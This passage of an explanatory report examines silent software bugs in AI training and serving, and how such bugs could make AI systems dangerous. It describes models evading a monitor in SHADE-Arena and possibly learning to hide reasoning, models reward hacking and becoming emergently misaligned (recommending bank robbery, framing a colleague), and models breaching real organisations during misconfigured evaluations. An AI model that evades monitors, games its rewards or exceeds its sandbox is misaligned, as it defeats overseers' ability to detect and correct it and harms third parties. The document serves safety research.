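The early studies drew on GitHub, where programmers share code and report problems, and on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Islam, Nguyen and colleagues examined programs built on five neural-network libraries in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019). They identified five types of bug and ten root causes, according to *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024). The same group later found that fixing one bug in such programs may introduce another, much as Adams had found at IBM.

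Humbatova and colleagues based their *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) on 1,059 posts and issues and interviews with 20 developers, then checked the result with 21 others, as *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) describes. The taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five groups. Faults in the design of the model or its training mostly led to poor performance, which might be the only sign a developer sees.

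*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, by Tambon and colleagues, found 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 closed issues about Keras, the high-level interface of TensorFlow. That is 6.6% of the issues, but the share of bugs that are silent is probably higher, since many issues are not bugs and some silent bugs are hard to reproduce. According to *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks found that 24.3% gave wrong results without a crash.

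Recent studies cover the software behind large language models. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu and Niu, 2025) analysed 308 resolved bugs in three frameworks that spread a model over many processors. Some had causes that don't arise on a single machine, such as faulty communication between processors. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined bugs in five programs that run trained models, and over 35% of those bugs showed symptoms other than a crash.

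Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models to users. They studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests. The causes occurred throughout the software stack, and about a fifth involved only numerical rounding.

Other researchers have tested training software directly instead of relying on reports. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) detected 11 known silent bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. TrainCheck learns rules from training runs known to be good and flags new runs that break them. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, according to *torchtest2* (2026).

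Wen and colleagues checked three training frameworks with five recently released models at Amazon in September and October 2026. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In 27 cases the cause was in other software the framework depended on. Bugs in shared code can lead to common-cause failures. In one framework, for example, the same faulty export code left out a configuration file for three models.

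### Why training hides errors

While a model trains, developers watch the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the training data. If the loss falls steadily, the model is fitting its data, but the data may still be wrong or part of the model may be faulty.

Training can compensate for a faulty component, because it adjusts the weights to whatever the component actually produces. If one layer outputs twice the value it should, the next layer can learn weights half as large, and the predictions come out the same. Training may only partly compensate for a more complicated fault, but the loss can still fall.

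Wen and colleagues found an extreme case in gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI. The loading code swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts, which are specialised parts of the network. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their dimensions. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell, and the run passed checks designed to find unstable training. Those checks didn't compare the starting loss with an expected value, though anyone who knew that value would have noticed the problem.

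Other problems left even less trace. In one run, the software stored weights with so few digits that small adjustments were lost. A training step left unchanged 92% of the sampled weights it should have changed, yet the loss looked normal. In another run, the loss calculation left out the marker that ends a reply, so the model never learned to stop. The loss still fell as usual because the model learned from the rest of each conversation. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed the stability checks.

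Random variation makes small errors harder to see. An earlier study that Wen and colleagues cite found that accuracy differed by up to 2.9 percentage points between identical training runs, even with the same random seed. A bug that lowers accuracy by one point could go unnoticed within that range. Developers could average over many runs, but nobody repeats a months-long run of a large model just to check for bugs. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug in which code selected the wrong word representations when it split the model across processors. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run.

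Machine-learning code also often has no known correct output to check against. A programmer can test a sorting routine by checking that the list is in order, but nobody knows in advance which weights a trained model should have or exactly what it should write. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* suggests watching for symptoms such as incoherent text and repeated phrases, but a fluent wrong answer has neither symptom.

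Gu and colleagues describe a bug that affected Google's Gemma 3 model. Asked for the total cost of a food delivery, the model gave the right answer, $29, in a reference program. In vLLM, another program for running models, it worked out the price of each item correctly but then added up the wrong numbers and answered $100. The cause was a mistake in how vLLM restricted which earlier words the model could use. The error could easily be mistaken for bad arithmetic by the model, and developers spent months on wrong explanations.

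As in that case, researchers can compare a program with a second implementation they trust. This misses any mistake that both contain. Wen and colleagues report that comparing results from two types of processor missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that another tool had found. A new design may not have a second implementation, so Wen and colleagues couldn't use their check on the layers of the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A new reward function is probably even harder to check, because the only reference may be what its author intended.

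### What the samples leave out

Studies based on bug reports include only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, and many include only those that were also fixed. Crashes are easier to notice than wrong results, so these studies probably understate the share of silent bugs. Wen and colleagues deliberately looked for silent problems, which made up 52% of their total, compared with 24.3% in the study of fixed framework bugs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Wen and colleagues tested new models whose code few people had used, but the difference is in the expected direction.

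Even reported bugs can be hard to find. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) describes a study of bug reports about speed and accuracy in deep-learning frameworks. Depending on the group, 69% to 100% of the closed reports had no classification or had a title, label or description that didn't match the bug. Researchers who search by label or keyword, as Gu and colleagues did, will miss some of these. Until recently, researchers also paid little attention to compilers, which translate a model's code into instructions for a processor, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026).

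If two people search the same code independently, they can compare their lists to estimate how many bugs nobody has found. Suppose one finds 100 bugs, the other finds 80, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found a tenth of the first person's bugs, so the second person's 80 are probably about a tenth of the total, which would be 800. Together they found 170, which leaves about 630. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, but some are harder for everyone, so the true number is usually higher than this estimate.

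Only 85 of NOVA's 14,090 findings matched anything in the public record, and most of those appeared there only after NOVA found them, according to Help Net Security. If the findings are real, a great many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. But the overlap can't give a reliable estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities, because the public record doesn't come from a search of the same projects with the same effort.

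These samples come mostly from public code. The companies that build the most capable models write their own training, reward and monitoring code, which outside researchers can't search. The public learns about bugs in that code mainly from what the companies disclose.

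## Bugs found in the training and serving of frontier models

Between July 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI published accounts of bugs in the software that trains their models or runs them for users. Anthropic and OpenAI had each accidentally let the reward function read a model's chain of thought. Other bugs made models give users worse answers or, in xAI's case, write extremist posts.

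### Claude's reasoning and the reward function

Anthropic tries not to base training rewards for its Claude models on their chain of thought. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, to clarify that it had continued this practice (Anthropic, 2025).

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was an exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in February, disclosed that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect its reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The error is worse in such episodes because developers particularly want to see a model's honest reasoning when somebody asks for help with something harmful.

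Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a separate error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are simulated tasks with their own scoring code. In some of these environments, the scoring code had access to the model's chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of episodes, at least 800 times the share in the February disclosure. It occurred in tasks that involved office work or operating a computer through its graphical interface, and in a small set of science and engineering tasks.

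The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had apparently not noticed it in February, since the system card for Opus 4.6 mentioned only the smaller error. It later reported that the error had also affected 7.8% of episodes in the training of Claude Opus 4.7, which brought the number of affected models to at least four.

Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for ways to earn reward without doing the task and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It also monitored the model's behaviour during training. Neither the checks nor the monitoring would obviously reveal this bug, because the scoring code could receive text it was never supposed to have even if the task was sound and the model behaved normally.

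### What the exposure did to the models

Anthropic doesn't know whether the larger error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason out of sight. The effect depends largely on how the scoring code handled the reasoning text. A program that checks a spreadsheet for the right total would probably ignore it. But in some cases the scorer was a preference model, like the one that scored GPT-2's continuations, and such a model could easily score reasoning higher if it reads well.

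Some test results are consistent with damage. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 evaded the monitor in 18% of attempts, significantly more often than earlier models. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that stealthy success in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to about 3.8%.

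Greater capability, rather than the bugs, may be the reason, since a more capable model may be better at controlling what it writes. Anthropic also suggests two things that may explain why its models don't reliably mention side tasks. It begins a model's training with reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, and its recent models sometimes write text that resembles reasoning in their answers, which the reward does cover. To separate the explanations, somebody would have to train the same model again without the bugs and compare the two.

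Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in its choice of words or punctuation. Researchers trained one copy of the model on the original reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on a paraphrase, which would have erased most hidden messages. The two copies performed about equally well on a mathematics competition. This is good evidence against hidden messages, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the bugs' effects, because a model that had learned to leave things out of its reasoning could pass the same test, and because most of the exposed episodes were in other subjects.

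Fixing a bug doesn't necessarily undo its effects. If a bug taught one model to write less candid reasoning, a successor trained on that model's transcripts may pick up the habit even if its own training run has no bug. Anthropic acknowledges a similar influence on its current models, which learned from transcripts of earlier ones, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

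### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

The strongest public criticism came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), Redwood objects mainly to the repetition and argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the smaller error, so that the same thing could not happen again. Redwood guesses that many groups were writing environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks of work, and that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the larger error.

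Redwood doesn't think the bugs made these models dangerous, but it worries that a similar lapse with a much more capable model could be fatal, and that such lapses will become more likely as companies hand more of their development work to AI systems. A developer that wrongly believes it has kept a model's reasoning out of training may also trust that reasoning too much when it assesses the model's safety.

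Redwood notes in its post that Anthropic didn't rely much on the chain of thought when arguing that Mythos Preview was safe, so protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority. Redwood therefore doesn't treat the errors as representative of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company tries harder on the parts its argument depends on. This makes the bugs limited evidence about the reliability of Anthropic's main safeguards. The concern remains, though, because Anthropic itself reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

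A Redwood researcher guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training. He thinks the main influence is probably the ordinary reward for answers rather than the accidents, since Claude doesn't sharply distinguish between answering and thinking.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed during training. Redwood attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid the practice. If the people who wrote the code meant it to work that way, it was a questionable decision and shouldn't be counted as a bug.

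### The same mistake at OpenAI

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake, and that some graders had seen the chain of thought during the reinforcement learning of several recent models. A grader is a language model that scores a record of what the model in training did, and its score influences the reward.

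OpenAI built an automated system to detect when graders were exposed to a model's chain of thought, and found the problem by running the system on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* cites OpenAI's figure that the grader involved scored 1.5% of trajectories (records of individual attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models.

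OpenAI then looked for damage by comparing the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. It found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score.

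Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He estimated around a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning.

The remaining doubt is about rare events. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one of every thousand affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while still having it. Its reasoning would otherwise be unchanged, so the monitorability score wouldn't change, and a comparison of average scores could easily miss the difference.

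Redwood tried to work out how much pressure of this kind could have gone unnoticed. Graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree with each other about 3% of the time when their instructions differ slightly, so the comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores. The share of training affected could then be as high as

1.5% × 1% = 0.015%

This is a small share of a very large training run. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 0.015% of it is 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more reinforcement learning than researchers used in nearly all published experiments on how quickly such training damages a chain of thought. OpenAI treats the true size of the run as a commercial secret.

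OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning. All but one of them involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A model's tendency to occasionally reveal a bad goal may change at a different speed.

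Even in the bad case, the safeguard would probably not have failed completely. A model that had learned not to mention a goal would probably still need to reason about any harmful action it took, and a monitor could catch it then. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that something was wrong with the model. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this bug, since a model can pick up the same habits from its predecessors' transcripts or from rewards on its answers.

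OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of the post and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but some claims still rest on evidence that OpenAI did not share. Redwood's reviewer wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected the evidence to reassure people.

### Bugs that reached users

Unlike the exposure of reasoning, which was invisible from outside, a failure at Elon Musk's company xAI was public. On 8 July 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. In an apology a few days later, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model and was independent of it. By its account, the update had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok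 was answering. Grok then echoed extremist views from users' posts. xAI removed the outdated code.

If this account is right, a small change outside the model's weights made its behaviour much worse. Classifying the incident as a bug relies on xAI's account. Someone had originally written the instructions on purpose, and the mistake was that they came back into use. People noticed quickly because Grok was posting in public. The same fault in a system used inside a company might have lasted longer.

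Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes less dramatic faults that were harder to find. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

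On 25 August Anthropic also introduced a faulty configuration on some of its servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault came from a latent compiler bug. Also on 25 August, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next token, which triggered the bug and sometimes caused the software to exclude the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the problem for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected other models. An earlier workaround had been hiding the bug, but Anthropic removed it, believing the underlying cause was fixed.

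User complaints prompted the investigation. Anthropic's own tests had not shown the decline clearly, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed inconsistent. A capable model can apparently hide bugs in the software that runs it, just as training can hide a faulty component.

In April 2026, OpenAI also described how a badly chosen reward had spread a verbal habit through its models. The code worked as intended, so this was not a bug.

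### What rate the cases support

The table lists the disclosed bugs, together with the reversed reward of 2019.

| Bug | Share affected | Duration | How it came to light | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reward reversed | Whole run | One training run | Researchers saw the output after training | A wasted run |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning exposed in misuse-related tasks | Under 0.01% of episodes | Mostly late in one training run | Developer disclosed it in February 2026 | Unknown |
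| Four Claude models, reasoning exposed in office, computer-use and science tasks | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 7.8% for Opus 4.7 | Training of four models | Developer disclosed it in April 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and other models, reasoning exposed | 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Training of several models | Automated scan of past runs | No clear damage |
| Grok, outdated instructions restored | Replies on X | 16 hours | Public posts | Extremist messages |
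| Claude Sonnet 4, requests misrouted | 0.8% of requests, 16% in the worst hour | At least a month | User complaints | Worse answers |
| Claude models, faulty server configuration | Some requests | About a week | User complaints | Stray characters and errors |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly others, compiler bug | Some requests | At least ten days | User complaints | Worse answers |

These eight cases don't give a rate of bugs per training run. To calculate one, we would need to know how many runs there were and what share of the bugs the companies disclosed. If companies disclosed k bugs in N runs, and this was a fraction d of all the bugs of that kind, the average number per run is

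k / (d × N)

The companies disclosed three exposures of reasoning, so k is 3. If they disclosed half of such bugs and carried out 30 relevant runs, the average is 0.2 bugs per run. If they disclosed a tenth and carried out 3,000 runs, it is 0.01. Neither pair of assumptions is obviously wrong. The number of relevant runs is uncertain because developers do many small experimental runs for each model they release, and it isn't clear which should count.

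The rate also depends on whether we count bugs or the models they affect. The larger Anthropic error is one bug, but it affected four models, so counting affected models gives a much higher rate.

Disclosure is also voluntary, and companies can report only the bugs they detect. OpenAI learned of its error only because it had built a scanner for it. Anthropic says its checks before training found and fixed numerous problems with environments, but it does not list them. The published cases therefore include only bugs that got past the checks, that somebody later noticed, and that the company decided to describe. A company with a longer list may have worse code, or it may search harder and be more open about what it finds.

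Two leading developers wanted to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, and both failed to do so in models they later released. It is therefore reasonable to expect at least one silent error in each major developer's reward code over several years of development, and estimates that treat such an error as a remote possibility are too low.

None of the eight bugs caused a catastrophe, and most had effects that were modest or that nobody has been able to measure. Only the 2019 bug reversed what a model was trained to do. The exposures of reasoning may have weakened a safeguard, but that would matter only if the model also had a harmful tendency that the safeguard could have revealed.

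## How a bug could make an AI system dangerous rather than useless

Most bugs in training code make a model worse at everything, because its skills depend on nearly all of that code working. To make a system dangerous, a bug has to leave those skills intact and either change what the system does with them or disable a safeguard. Only a small part of the code can contain such a bug, including the code that computes the reward, the tests and monitors around the model, and the settings that determine what the model can access.

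A bug could make an AI system dangerous in four ways. It could reverse the objective, make a grader reward cheating, silently disable a safeguard or a test, or connect a test environment to the real world. The first two change the model itself, while the last two can cause harm only through what the model already tends to do.

### A reversed objective

The clearest demonstration that a reversal can leave a system's skills intact was a deliberate experiment, which Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in 2022. It used a company's drug-design model, which proposed molecules and was normally rewarded for predicted biological activity and penalised for predicted toxicity. The researchers made the scoring reward predicted toxicity instead and kept the reward for predicted activity. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, they used publicly available data.

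The model generated tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, according to the review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) puts the number at 40,000. The candidates included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody synthesised any of them, so the predictions remain untested. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm about AI-designed weapons unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons.

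That objection concerns misuse. The experiment is informative about accidents because the model had already learned a lot about molecules, so reversing the sign did not reduce its skill. This resembles the arrangement that the most sceptical participant in the 2020 forum thread considered dangerous, in which developers code a goal into a system that has already learned its subject. If the change had been an accident, the bug would have been almost the entire cause of the dangerous output, because nothing else in the model favoured poisons. But the model could only produce a list. A catastrophe would also have required people to make the substances and release them, and a drug company would probably notice that they were nerve agents.

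Reinforcement learning on language models gives less predictable results. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little under random rewards or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) repeated the experiment and also tried rewarding wrong answers. The Qwen model still improved, while a Llama model changed little at first and eventually declined.

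Researchers disagree about why a meaningless reward can help. The Qwen model may have memorised the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen's gains under random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Another explanation is that a limit on how far each training step can change the model amplifies its existing tendency to reason in a code-like style. Other researchers think this effect is too small to explain the gains and that the model's initial strength matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm.

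*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that accuracy on another benchmark rose only slightly. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it may simply have learned to present its answers in the expected format.

These results are partly reassuring, because a model's habits from pretraining can outweigh a broken reward, and reversing the reward may then do very little. But a developer who watched only the MATH-500 score would have concluded that training was going well. *Checking the Checkers* warns that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

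A more capable model did learn from a reversed reward. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers. They trained it separately on health advice, legal advice, car maintenance and computer code, where the grader favoured insecure programs. In every subject except health, the model eventually earned close to the maximum reward.

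The results may differ from those of the mathematics experiments because the rewarded behavior was easier for the model to find. A model that knows how to service a car can give bad advice in many ways, and the grader would have rewarded most of them. When only one particular wrong answer to an equation earns reward, a model is much less likely to find it.

The o3-mini models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to their training. They became less coherent as training continued, so the researchers tested the latest version of each that was incoherent less than 5% of the time. A model in a long training run with a reversed reward might therefore be harmful and still coherent for a while before it visibly breaks down. A version of o3-mini without safety training changed much more than the ordinary one, so the result depended on the model's starting tendencies as well as on the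 grader.

A reversed reward could cause a catastrophe only if the opposite of what it was meant to encourage were harmful on a large scale. Reversing a reward for working software would teach a model to write broken software, which usually doesn't cause harm on that scale. The model would also have to apply what it had learned outside its training tasks, have real power, and act without anyone reading its output first. The GPT-2 bug met only the last of these conditions, because nobody was reading the model's output at the time.

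### A grader that rewards cheating

A faulty grader may misjudge only a minority of answers. Suppose it gives one point to each answer it accepts, and accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. On average, a correct answer then earns a − b more points than a wrong one. If a is 95% and b is 10%, the difference is 0.85, and training still favours correct answers. If the difference is zero, the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

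Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but a bug that always accepts one particular trick is more serious. With the error rates above, a model that solves 30% of its tasks honestly earns an average reward of

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355

If ending the program before the tests run always counts as a pass, a model that uses this trick gets a reward of 1. Training will reinforce the trick once the model tries it often enough. Researchers call this reward hacking.

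*Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can't exploit a bug in its grader if it is too weak to produce the necessary trick. But ability isn't the only factor. One Llama model resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A bug that was harmless for years could therefore become harmful when a company trains its next model with the same grader.

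Cheating on programming tests may change how a model behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The models then became toxic and gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as teaching material, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. The models therefore seem to have learned from the context in which the assistant wrote the code, as well as from the code itself.

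Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and also found it in models trained on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and personal finance. They tested each model on 44 prompts. One version of GPT-4o, trained only on incorrect car-maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it would be harder for people checking the data to spot.

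The researchers then looked for an explanation with a tool that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. The likely explanation is that pretraining taught the model to imitate such characters, and training on bad advice then made one of them more prominent.

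A misaligned model can still give coherent answers. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

All of these researchers chose training data or rewards that were wrong throughout. A faulty grader in a real company would more likely leave loopholes in otherwise useful tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit such loopholes in the company's own training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found weaker evidence. A model they trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

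Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because they don't have its models or training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. They gave the models difficult programming problems and left three loopholes in the tests. In some runs, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention them.

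Most models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes. After training on the documents, the two Olmo 3 models learned to cheat, but the two OpenAI GPT-OSS models did not. The researchers then gave the models six misalignment tests, one of which checked whether a model would frame a colleague. The table shows the results for the Olmo models. A range means the researchers trained the model more than once.

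| How the model learned of the loopholes | Model | Misaligned answers, average of six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% |
| Both, by mistake | Olmo 7B | 10.1–14.8% | 44–71% |
| Both, by mistake | Olmo 32B | 5.6% | 16% |

The averages depend heavily on the colleague test, which contributed almost 11 points in the run that scored 12.8%. Cheating doesn't explain all of the misalignment. The documents raised the scores of two models before any reinforcement learning, and the smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misalignment even when the researchers closed the loopholes.

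The two methods were combined by accident, when a misconfiguration added the prompt about loopholes to runs that should have used only the documents. These runs produced the most extreme answers in the project, so a configuration bug contributed to worse behaviour in a working model, though in an experiment designed to produce bad behaviour. The same mistake significantly lowered the misalignment score of the largest GPT-OSS model.

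These studies are weak evidence of imminent danger. The researchers told the models about the loopholes, took most of the versions they tested from just after cheating had peaked, and chose the most striking transcripts by hand. Golechha and colleagues disclose these choices and call their own results inconsistent. The tests mostly measure what a model would say or do in an invented situation. Someone would probably notice a model that recommends robbing a bank. Deception in the middle of a long programming task is less dramatic but would worry a developer more.

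The damage was also easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour was still above its original level after the extra training. Ordinary later training could undo much of the harm from a faulty grader, even if the developer never learned of the fault. A faulty grader used last could also undo the benefits of earlier training, and the researchers advise developers to check data most carefully near the end of training.

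A bug that affects only a small part of training may not be enough to make an AI system dangerous. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

A reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers in place of people, may be more fragile than the model it trains. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tested whether narrow training can invert reward models' judgements, and compared them with language models built from the same starting networks and trained on the same 1,000 pairs of answers. None of the language models changed nearly as much as the reward models did. If a data-loading bug swapped the preferred and rejected answers in one small file, the reward model might therefore also favour worse answers on subjects outside that file. Every model later trained on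 its scores would then have a partly reversed objective.

A habit learned from a faulty grader could cause a catastrophe only if it survived the rest of training, got past the developer's tests and carried over to consequential work. The model would also need enough skill and access to do large-scale harm, and would have to pursue it persistently rather than in a few per cent of its answers. The bug pushes the model towards the habit, but much of the outcome depends on the model's existing tendencies, since models of similar size responded very differently to the same loopholes.

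### A safeguard or test that silently stops working

A fault in a safeguard doesn't affect the model's skills. Suppose a program asks a model 1,000 questions and counts the dangerous answers, but a bug makes it record every dangerous answer as blank. The developer sees the zero they hoped for and has no reason to look for a bug. A false alarm, by contrast, gets attention because someone has to deal with it. Golechha and colleagues, for instance, found that the tests they had taken from Anthropic's study sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment, and corrected them.

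Bayes' rule shows how much such a bug can matter. Suppose 1 in 100 models is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and passes all the others. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%

If a bug makes the test pass every model, the risk rises tenfold to 1%. It can't go higher, because only 1% of models were dangerous to begin with. All the harm comes from the model's own tendencies, and the bug only stops the test from preventing it.

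A working test can miss a change too. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the misalignment score was still 0%, but Wang and colleagues measured a substantial rise in the toxic-persona feature. The model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks showed the same pattern. A developer who knew which feature to watch would have had an early warning, but the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned.

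A single setting can make a safeguard less useful without changing the safeguard's code. Golechha and colleagues trained their larger Olmo model with and without a KL penalty, the term that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the model cheated and discussed the cheating in its chain of thought. With the largest penalty the researchers tried, it still cheated, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. They don't know why this happens, but suggest that the second model may have memorised the trick. A monitor that reads the reasoning could have caught the first model much more easily, although the researchers measured less misalignment in the second.

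If a developer changed that setting by mistake, the monitor would keep running and its reports would look better than before. Accidentally exposing chains of thought to graders could do the same kind of damage. A catastrophe could follow only if the model had a dangerous tendency from some other source, every other safeguard missed it, and the fault lasted until the model had an opportunity to cause large-scale harm. The fault could last for months, because nothing in the model's ordinary work would reveal that a test had failed.

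### A test environment connected to the real world

Developers sometimes ask a model to attack computers in a closed environment to find out how dangerous it could be. If a configuration bug leaves the environment open, the model has the same skills and instructions, but its actions have real effects. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

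A model can cause this kind of harm without having a bad goal, because it may mistake the real system for part of the exercise. The misconfiguration gives the model access, and its skill and persistence can turn that access into harm. A cautious model might stop when it sees signs that a target is real, but one trained to finish tasks regardless of the consequences might carry on. The same bug therefore becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, even if developers make it no more often.

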